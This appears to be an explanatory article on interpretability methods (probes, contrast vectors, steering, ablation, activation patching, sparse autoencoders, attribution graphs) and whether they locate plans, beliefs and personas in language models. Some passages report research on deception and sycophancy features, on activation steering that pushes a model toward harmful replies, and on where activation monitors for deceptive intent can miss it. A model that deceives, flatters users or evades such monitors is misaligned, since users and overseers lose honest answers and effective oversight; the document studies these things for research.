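# Can interpretability find planning, social reasoning and personas inside language models?

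## What a higher-level feature is and what would show that a model has one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their output has properties that extend over many words. For example, a poem keeps to its rhyme scheme, a story stays consistent about which character knows where the money is, and a chatbot stays polite through an hour of abuse. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's output from the numbers the network computes while producing it. Researchers have not settled whether a plan, a belief about somebody else's belief, or a character trait exists inside the model as something they can locate and change, or whether these words only describe the finished text.

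### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in steps called layers. At each token's position in the text, it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. The layers in between add whatever the model has worked out about that token, and after the last layer a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

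In a transformer, information moves between positions through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. At every layer, each position produces a key, which serves as a label, and a value, which carries content. A later position compares its own query with the earlier keys and adds a weighted mix of the corresponding values to its residual stream.

Language models are trained in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of mostly human writing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that some understanding of psychology helps with this, since a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one. Post-training then teaches the model to answer users as a particular character, usually an AI assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the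 model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's novel.

### Low-level and higher-level features

A feature is a property that a model represents internally, and most researchers take it to be a direction in the space of activations (the numbers inside the running network). *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) formally defines a feature as the dot product w · r, where r is the residual stream at a given layer and position, and w is a vector with the same number of entries. This number measures how far r points along w.

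Researchers look for features in directions rather than individual neurons because single neurons respond to several kinds of feature at once, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from two hypotheses that would explain this. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent meaningful concepts as directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, they also represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions, since a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more than thousands of these. Both remain hypotheses, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that some learned representations are not linear.

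Take a short text:

> The guards had all gone home that night;
> "What keys?" said Tom, and slipped them out of sight.

At "guards", it helps to represent that the word is a plural noun, because the coming verb has to agree with it. This is a low-level feature because it describes one word and matters only for the next few. Two other facts about the couplet affect much more of the text. The first is that the second line must end in "-ight", so every word from "What" onwards has to lead naturally to "sight". The second is that Tom is lying. This is not stated anywhere in the text, so a reader has to infer it from the mismatch between what he says and what he does with the keys. It affects anything that Tom, or a guard who comes back early, might do next.

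A higher-level feature must both stand for something abstract (a goal, a belief, a character) and influence many tokens of output. *Verbalizable Representations* lists part of speech and the length of a line in characters as low-level bookkeeping. Its higher-level abstractions include entities such as the Golden Gate Bridge, psychological states such as desperation, and the awareness of being in an evaluation. But a bridge feature that only helped the model finish the phrase "Golden Gate" would not qualify, because it would influence too few tokens.

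The word "lying" is also ambiguous. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. In the couplet, Tom lies. Researchers have to establish whether a direction that becomes active at "What keys?" represents the topic of lying, Tom's dishonesty, or dishonesty by whoever is speaking, including the model's own assistant character.

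### Three grades of evidence

Decoding is the weakest grade of evidence. Researchers recover the property from the activations alone, typically with a simple classifier called a probe. Templeton and colleagues did something similar for single features. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly a thousand snippets of text that activated a feature matched its proposed meaning. For the four features they examined, the strongest activations all matched. Decoding usually shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

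In a cautionary case, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of fifteen emotions a speaker in a dialogue was feeling, even when the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. It named the hidden emotion correctly in 76% of dialogues held back from training, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of its training data.

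Control is stronger evidence. Researchers change the representation while the model runs and observe a change in behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an intermediate "Texas" concept inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers swapped it for "California", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model evidently uses the intermediate step, although the output in this test was only one word.

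Claims about planning, social reasoning and personas need evidence at the grade of organisation, where the representation shapes many tokens of output in the way the concept predicts. Suppose researchers find a direction for the ending "sight" at the start of Tom's line and replace it with one for "light". The representation was functioning as a plan if the words in between change so that the line leads naturally to "light". If the model only changes the last word, or writes "light" straight away, the researchers have found a way to promote a word. Similarly, if they change the representation of Tom's lie to that of an honest mistake, Tom should stop hiding the keys, answer the returning guard differently and perhaps help to look for them. Researchers need to derive such predictions from the concept, ideally before running the experiment, because a jumble of altered text would also count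 as a change in behaviour.

### Why neither good output nor the training objective settles it

The text alone can't show whether a model planned a rhyme, because a model that improvises can produce the same couplet. It can write the second line word by word, attending only to sense, and then pick a final word that both fits and rhymes. English has plenty of candidates ending in "-ight". Anthropic's researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise in this way when they studied a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". They looked for one pathway that made the final word fit the sense and a parallel one that made it rhyme, but what they saw inside the model changed their minds.

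Sharkey and colleagues collect other cases where equally good results concealed a different method. Image models tend to recognise elephants by texture more than by shape, and have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) with a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

Training can reward a language model for computing something that helps predict a token ten words later, even though the model is scored only on next-token prediction. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) explains why. The training loss is a sum over all positions in a text, and position j attends to what the model computed at an earlier position i. When training adjusts the weights, part of the adjustment therefore reflects how the computation at i affected the error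 at j. That part favours computation at i that helps with later predictions, even if it makes the prediction at i somewhat worse.

Wu and colleagues tested whether real models respond to that reward by comparing two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help there but will help later. Under breadcrumbs, it computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, with the cross-position terms removed, and compared them with ordinary ones.

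An artificial task showed clearly that transformers can compute in advance what later positions will need. At each position the model receives a random number x and usually has to return it, but occasionally it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute the sines in advance, even when the sum was required only 1% of the time and about nine in ten of the stored sines would never be used. Myopic models did little better than a model that always answers zero.

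Natural language gave a much weaker signal. GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A version that could not draw on earlier positions reached only 5.33, so most of the benefit of context came from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. Those models started from ordinary pre-trained weights, which makes the comparison less clean.

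Rofin and colleagues found a wider gap, 2.53 against 3.29, in tiny models trained on children's stories. The two results are hard to compare directly because the texts and training methods differ. As described, the later study also withholds the cross-position signal from the weights that produce keys and values, which is a harsher restriction. Myopic training left grammatical features such as parts of speech mostly intact, so the myopic models were not lacking simple syntax.

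The same paper describes a third way that a feature with no immediate use can arise. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions will also run at others where it is not. A feature that is useless for the next token is therefore weak evidence of foresight. Rofin and colleagues also studied Google's Gemma 2 2B, where a simple linear map can predict tokens up to five places ahead to some extent. They found that this map relied less on features that mainly serve later tokens than on features that serve the next one. They read this as strong support for breadcrumbs, which it is for short-range prediction in a model of this size, but it is little evidence about a rhyme eight words away in a model many times larger. How far ahead a model computes also seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), computation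 before the first output token relates mostly to the next few tokens when the model writes strings from a formal grammar, but stays informative about much later tokens when the model has to find a path through a graph.

So next-token training permits higher-level features, and sometimes pays for them, without guaranteeing any in particular.

### Held, looked up or recomputed

Suppose researchers do establish that a model represents Tom's lie. Where is that representation while the model writes the next fifty words?

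A higher-level feature might be held, meaning that the same direction is active at every position along the way. Or it might be active at only a few positions. Later positions would then retrieve it through attention when needed, or work it out again from the text. A transformer has no counterpart to a neuron that keeps firing between tokens. Each position starts from its own token and what attention brings in, so the model has to write even a held feature again at every position.

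Evidence from Sofroniew and colleagues suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieves a person's emotion when it is needed rather than keeping it active throughout. They wrote scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. At a word such as "her", the direction for that woman's emotion was weakly active in the early layers and more active in the later ones, as if the model were retrieving it on demand. They also used a classifier for fifteen emotions to look for a state that stays active throughout, but it failed to find one. They conclude that if such a state exists, it is probably either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens.

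There are also hints that models hold some features across tokens. In two prompts that differed only in whether a marriage had been going well or badly, the late layers kept a small difference in the "happy" direction through an identical passage about an anniversary party. *Verbalizable Representations* describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 being told to "introspect deeply" while counting to five. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked high in a readout of its middle layers, although it output only numbers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that splits activations into features and learns a separate timescale for each. The slow features capture broad topics and the fast ones favour nouns. Models may well hold topic where they do not hold emotion, but the tool carries its own state from token to token, so some of the persistence may come from the tool rather than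 the model.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its activations during use and raising an alarm at, say, an intention to deceive. If the model holds the intention, a check at almost any token will catch it. But if the model looks it up, the information may be stored in the keys and values of a sentence three paragraphs earlier, and a check at the wrong token will miss it. The monitor then has to read every position or know which ones to read. Some positions predict the reply better than others. Over eight test prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, had a correlation of 0.87 with readings in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

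Removing a feature runs into the same difficulty, because deleting a direction at one position leaves any copies at earlier positions, which attention can still read. Deleting those copies too still leaves the text, from which the model can compute the same information again. An inactive feature doesn't prove much either. Templeton and colleagues showed that strong activation of their chosen features marked the right concept, but had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present.

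## How a suspected feature is tested: probes, steering and patching

A researcher who suspects that a model represents Tom's lie starts by writing a few hundred short scenes in which somebody lies and a few hundred in which somebody tells the truth. She runs the model on each scene and saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position, such as the quotation mark that closes the character's speech. She then has a vector, h, and a label, lie or truth, for each scene.

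### Contrast vectors

The simplest way to get a direction out of these vectors is to subtract one average from another:

v = mean(h | A) − mean(h | B)

Here A is the set of scenes with a lie, and B is the set without one. The result, v, is a contrast vector. If A and B differ in a character trait, such as flattery, researchers call v a persona vector.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Take an invented model and four scenes:

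| Scene | h | Projection onto v |
|---|---|---|
| Lie 1 | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Lie 2 | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Honest 1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Honest 2 | (3, 0) | 1.8 |

The lies average (5, 5) and the honest scenes (2, 1), so the difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation h onto v is the dot product h · u. The lies have an average projection of 7 and the honest scenes 2, so the midpoint is 4.5. A new scene with h = (4, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, which is just below the midpoint, on the honest side.

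Averaging cancels out whatever varies at random between scenes, but not other systematic differences between A and B. If the liars mostly deny things and the honest characters mostly don't, v will partly be a direction for denial. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing matched pairs of scenes, in which Tom says the same words both times but in one scene has never seen the keys. They can also test v on a kind of lie missing from the examples, such as a boast or a forged letter.

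### Linear probes

A linear probe learns its direction instead of computing it from averages. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses the standard form, softmax(Wh + b). The matrix W has one row per label, so Wh + b gives each label a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b until the probabilities fit the labels, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on examples held back from training. With two labels, the probe's direction is the difference between the two rows of W. If training produced u as that direction, with an offset of −4.5, the new scene would get a score of −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% probability of lying.

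According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing was popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether they could extract properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations. But high accuracy may only mean that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech. In the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could only learn the labels by memorising each one. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

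They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but memorised much more of the control task, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

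*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that activations contain nothing that helps predict random labels. Its probe reached 74% on random labels, even though the paper's other results suggested that the probe was selective. Activations contain the identity of the word, so a probe that reads them well has an advantage on any task that depends on word identity.

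More recent work designs the control around a specific shortcut that a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes they tested beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another on AUROC, a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. For Tom's lie, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels among scenes that contain a denial, and separately among scenes that don't. A probe trained on these labels can use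 only the presence of a denial to predict them. If the real probe does no better, it is probably just detecting denials.

### Steering

Contrast vectors and probes only decode information from a model's activations. Steering is the most direct way to test whether the model uses that information. Researchers replace the activation h with h + αv at a chosen layer and position, where v is the direction being tested and α sets the strength, then let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.

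In the toy model, steering with α = 0.5 turns (4, 2) into (5.5, 4) and raises the projection from 4.0 to 6.5, close to the average for lies. The effect on the text depends on the later layers. Let x and y be the two entries of h, and suppose the later layers compute y − 3 and write "hid" if the result is positive and "gave" if it is negative. Steering changes the result from −1 to +1, so the model now writes that Tom hid the keys. But if the later layers compute 4x − 3y, the result is 10 both before and after steering, so the text stays the same. The contrast vector separates lies from honest answers equally well in both cases, but the model doesn't use it in the second.

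Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, apply this method to rhyme. They average activations over 85 opening lines for each rhyme, subtract one rhyme's average from another's, and add the resulting vector, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token. They let the model write the second line and count how many of 1,000 couplets end in the intended rhyme. A multiplier of 1 often worked too, but slightly larger values worked more consistently, which they attribute to error in estimating the vector.

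Too large a multiplier makes the output incoherent. With α = 5, the toy activation becomes (19, 22), although no entry in the four scenes exceeds 6. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, which was steered towards harmful replies on 313 prompts. At α = 1, all 313 replies were coherent, but only one was also harmful. At α = 3, 63 were coherent, and at α = 5 only four were. The number of coherent, harmful replies is therefore close to zero at both α = 1, where the steering was too weak, and α = 5, where almost all the replies were incoherent. Testing only one of these strengths could lead to the wrong conclusion, so researchers need to try a range and score coherence separately from the behaviour they are looking for.

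Researchers also need to compare the effect of v with that of an arbitrary push, usually a random vector of the same length added at the same place. If random vectors make Tom hide the keys about as often as v does, then Tom's honesty is easy to disturb, and the experiment gives no evidence that v represents lying. If researchers searched every layer and position for the one where v works best, they should run the same search for the random vectors.

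A failure to steer is harder to interpret. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that success varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives possible reasons, including that the strength needed may differ between texts and that the direction for a concept may change with context. The model could represent Tom's lie even if steering with a vector made from lies about money has no effect.

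### Ablation

Ablation removes the component of h along a direction:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The activation (4, 5) has a projection of 6.4 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), so ablation subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.16, −0.12). If the model still works normally without this component, researchers tend to conclude that the model didn't need it.

Even in the toy model, ablation overshoots the activation for an honest Tom. It sets every projection to 0, but the honest scenes average 2, so the result is further from lying than anything the model would normally produce. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute an average activation, since zero is not a special value for the network.

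The bigger problem is that the information often survives ablation. In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), an activation stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Ablating that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. If the model also reads the first entry, its performance collapses, and if it reads the second, its performance doesn't change. Neither outcome shows whether the model needed y, because y was available throughout.

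Jiang found that information can remain readable after the direction a probe found is ablated. He used small networks trained on tasks such as parity, where the network tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In one network, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the ablation, and a new probe trained on the ablated activations was 98.8% accurate. To address this, Jiang uses an older procedure that deletes a direction, trains a new probe, deletes the direction it finds, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing or a set number of directions has been deleted. Deleting dozens of directions does damage in itself, so he compares the result with deleting the same number of random ones.

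On parity and a similar task, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set of directions removed between 78% and 98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for random directions. So the networks depended heavily on information that had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was deleted. In one training run of the tenth case, the deletion was complete and the network still solved the task, which suggests that it didn't need the information at that layer, at least in linear form. These are tiny networks on artificial tasks, but the check only involves training one more probe after the ablation, which takes little enough compute to do on any model.

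The layer where a probe works best may also be the wrong one to ablate. When Jiang had Pythia-160M keep track of nested brackets, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but ablating a direction did the most harm at layer 7.

### Activation patching

Steering adds a vector that the researcher has built. Activation patching uses an activation that the model produced itself, on another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

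1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the replaced activation carried what the model needed to tell the two landmarks apart. Researchers usually measure the effect with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch has recovered (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75 of the gap.

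Patching can go in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two results differ. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. If the model has Tom hide the keys only when it represents both that he has them and that he is denying it, patching either fact alone into an honest scene will do nothing, but corrupting either one in the original scene will stop him from hiding them. If the model instead holds two copies of the lie and either is enough, patching in one copy will make him hide the keys, but corrupting one will not stop him. Networks can also compensate for damage, which makes the damaged component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of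 the effect of one that researchers had disabled.

A patch also copies every difference between the two runs at that position, including any the researcher didn't intend. In the toy model, replacing (4, 2) with (4, 5) raises the projection onto v from 4.0 to 6.4. It also reduces the component perpendicular to v from 2.0 to 0.2, and that component might represent who is speaking. In an honest scene where Tom has never seen the keys, he isn't lying, but he also has no keys to hide. A patch from that scene could stop him hiding the keys solely because it carries over the fact that he has none. The researcher needs another honest scene, in which Tom has the keys and admits it.

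*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applies such controls to real models. The researchers swapped activations inside a model's written reasoning, which often changed the candidate answer that the model mentioned next. Swapping in an activation from another mention of the same candidate left that candidate in place 98.2% of the time, and an arbitrary change of the same size had almost no effect, so the swap acted through the candidate's identity. But the model's final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. The researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none, so they don't claim that the final answer is independent of these activations. If they had measured only the next mention, they could easily have concluded that they had found the model's decision.

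The choice of measure or corrupted prompt can also mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that merely damages the model will lower the score for "Rome" and improve the logit difference without making "Paris" more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each score separately. Some studies corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's name instead of swapping in another landmark. In one test of factual recall, Zhang and Nanda found peak effects two to five times as large with noise as with a swap, and they suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends repeating any patching result with other measures, corruptions, random seeds and prompts.

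### Right answers by the wrong route

All of these interventions can create activations that would never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, patching the second entry of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also measures the same kind of divergence in real models, including with contrast vectors. The divergence is harmless if the later layers ignore the unnatural part, but it could also activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text and that happens to give the expected answer.

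Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers would notice when an intervention worked through the wrong pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", the common measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46. This is worse than guessing, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones. Liu and Chen had more success by holding the later neurons within their usual range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This identified most of the wrong pathways (0.82 to 1.00), unless each planted neuron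 stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% for one type of intervention, in which Liu and Chen barred an optimiser from using the genuine direction and had it search for another that worked. Success is weaker evidence the harder researchers have searched for a direction that produces the answer they want. A contrast vector is probably less exposed to this problem because it involves no such search.

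Repeating an intervention at a second token position helps test whether its effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions on Google's Gemma 3 that strongly affected the model's stated confidence. The same interventions at the next token disturbed the activations about as much but had a very different effect on confidence. General disruption would be expected to have similar effects at both positions.

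### When the probe succeeds and the patch does nothing

Imagine that a probe detects lying with 96% accuracy from the activation at the quotation mark after "What keys?", and that Tom hides the keys in 81% of the model's continuations. When researchers replace that activation with one from a scene in which Tom is honest, he still hides the keys in 80% of continuations.

This result is informative only if the patching procedure works. If the same procedure at the end of the line brings the figure down to 25%, the procedure works, and the model is relying on what it represents there. The representation of the lie at the quotation mark may be a by-product of reading the sentence, or a spare copy that the model can do without. Patching both positions together would help to tell these apart. If the figure then falls well below 25%, the representation at the quotation mark was contributing. Deleting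 the lie only at the quotation mark wouldn't make Tom honest, but a monitor could still read it there.

Ma and Rui found this pattern for rhyme in most of the models they tested. Activations at the end of the first line contained information about the coming rhyme, but patching them had almost no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* found both this pattern and its opposite in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that showed the objects, but patching those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

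*Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes an intermediate case in models that listen to speech and answer questions about it. The models' late layers contain more information about the speaker's tone of voice than their answers reflect. Steering along the contrast vector for tone shifted the answers in the matching direction, so the models could use the information but normally gave it too little weight. The researchers repeated the test by patching in activations from other recordings, to make sure the effect didn't depend on an artificial vector.

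## How researchers search without a suspect: feature dictionaries, attribution graphs and readouts in words

Contrast vectors and probes can only find concepts a researcher has already thought of, because the researcher has to write several hundred scenes for each one. Other methods start from the activations. They break an activation into parts or translate it into words, and the researcher then works out what the model was representing.

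### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model while the model's own weights stay fixed. It has two halves, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, write as:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation at one token position. The encoder, on the first line, gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. The remaining scores make up the sparse code, f(x). The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of the original activation. The dictionary has far more features than the activation has entries. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, Bhalla and colleagues use about 16,000 features, with about 20 active at a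 time.

Training adjusts the matrices to minimise this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. R is a penalty on active features, usually the sum of their scores, and λ sets its weight. Some SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep only the highest scores.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both solutions are exact, but the penalty is 7 for the first solution and 5 for the second, so training favours the second. The third direction is also the one that separated lies from honest answers in the previous section's toy model. An SAE could therefore find it without labelled scenes, but only if lies are common enough in the training text for the dictionary to include that direction.

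The features come without names, so researchers look at the passages where a feature is most active and guess what the passages have in common, or have another language model do it. Bhalla and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write a description of each feature, then asked it to use the description to sort passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. A good score shows that the description fits, but researchers still have to steer with the feature's decoder direction or ablate the feature to find out whether it affects the output.

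Templeton and colleagues showed in 2024 that this works on a large commercial model. Their biggest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. One was active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and at photographs of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. When they turned up a feature for sycophantic praise, the model congratulated a user on inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses". These interventions changed whole replies, as expected of higher-level features. But the researchers pushed the features far beyond their natural range, so the results are better evidence of what the features can do than of what they do in an ordinary conversation.

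The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them among the dictionary's 34 million. Failing to find a feature for a plan or a false belief is therefore poor evidence that the model has no such plan or belief.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features present at one place in the model, but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Much of that work happens in the MLPs, the part of each layer that processes every position separately, and an MLP mixes its inputs in ways that are hard to follow. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE with a different target. It reads what goes into an MLP and learns to predict what comes out, again through a small number of active features:

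MLP(x) ≈ W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Researchers can now replace each MLP with its transcoder. If they also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had on a particular prompt, everything between one transcoder feature and the next is linear, meaning that contributions simply add up. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same position is:

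a_i × (d_i · e_j)

Here a_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its decoder direction, and e_j is the encoder direction of feature j. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5, feature i adds 1.0 to the input of feature j. Contributions that pass through attention are calculated the same way, with an extra fixed matrix between the two directions.

An attribution graph maps these contributions for one prompt, leaving out the negligible ones. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". This route is only a hypothesis, because the graph describes a copy of the model with transcoders in it. The evidence about the real model comes from swapping "Texas" for "California".

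Wherever a transcoder imitates its MLP badly, the graph contains an error term that nobody can interpret. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also can't show why the model attended to one earlier word and not another. This matters for social reasoning, where the important step may well be choosing which earlier sentence to look up (the one in which Tom took the keys, or the one in which the guard left). Graphs are also slow to read. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph covers a single prompt, so according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it can show which features caused an output in one context, but not which concepts an activation generally makes the model ready to mention.

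### Why a dictionary can miss features that last

An SAE decomposes each position separately. Its training loss is a sum over positions, so shuffling the activations in the training data would not change it. The loss therefore does not favor features that stay active for a whole paragraph. The activations do contain information about earlier text, because attention has brought it in. But the SAE has a limited number of features, and if one for capital letters reduces the reconstruction error more than one for dishonest characters, it will learn the one for capital letters. Bhalla and colleagues cite a feature in a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that represents "The" at the start of a sentence.

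Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive the same problem from Bayes' rule. Minimising the SAE loss amounts to finding the most probable code for each activation, given an assumption about which codes are probable to begin with. Over a text of T tokens the penalties add up, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λR(f₁)) × … × exp(−λR(f_T))

Probabilities multiply like this when events are independent, so using an SAE amounts to assuming that the features active at one token carry no information about those at the next. It also means assuming that representing a typical token takes about as many features at the end of a text as at the beginning.

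Lubana and colleagues checked both assumptions against the activations of two language models. The number of dimensions needed to describe an activation rose steadily with its position in the text. The preceding 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one, which is partly expected because 500 vectors will span a good part of the space whatever they represent. But the activations had much more structure over time than an artificial signal whose statistics stay constant, so the assumption of independence looks wrong.

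They also prove that an SAE limited to fewer features than the activations need has to cut continuous regions into pieces. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. The SAE will divide the circle into arcs, and two almost identical activations on either side of a cut will have entirely different codes. For the same reason, a guard's slowly growing suspicion of Tom could show up as a series of unrelated features.

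Both groups proposed repairs. Bhalla and colleagues split the dictionary, with 20% of the features for high-level information and 80% for the rest. The high-level features first have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level ones fill in what is missing. A further term in the loss then encourages the high-level code z to stay similar from one token to the next:

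−log [exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1}^{(j)}))]

The function s measures the similarity between two codes, and the sum runs over the previous tokens of all the examples in the batch, most of which come from other texts. The term is small when a token's code is more similar to the previous token's code than to those of tokens from other texts. With one token from another text, a similarity of 0.9 to the previous token and 0.1 to the other token gives a loss of 0.37. An SAE can't minimise the loss by giving every token the same high-level code, because both similarities would then be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69.

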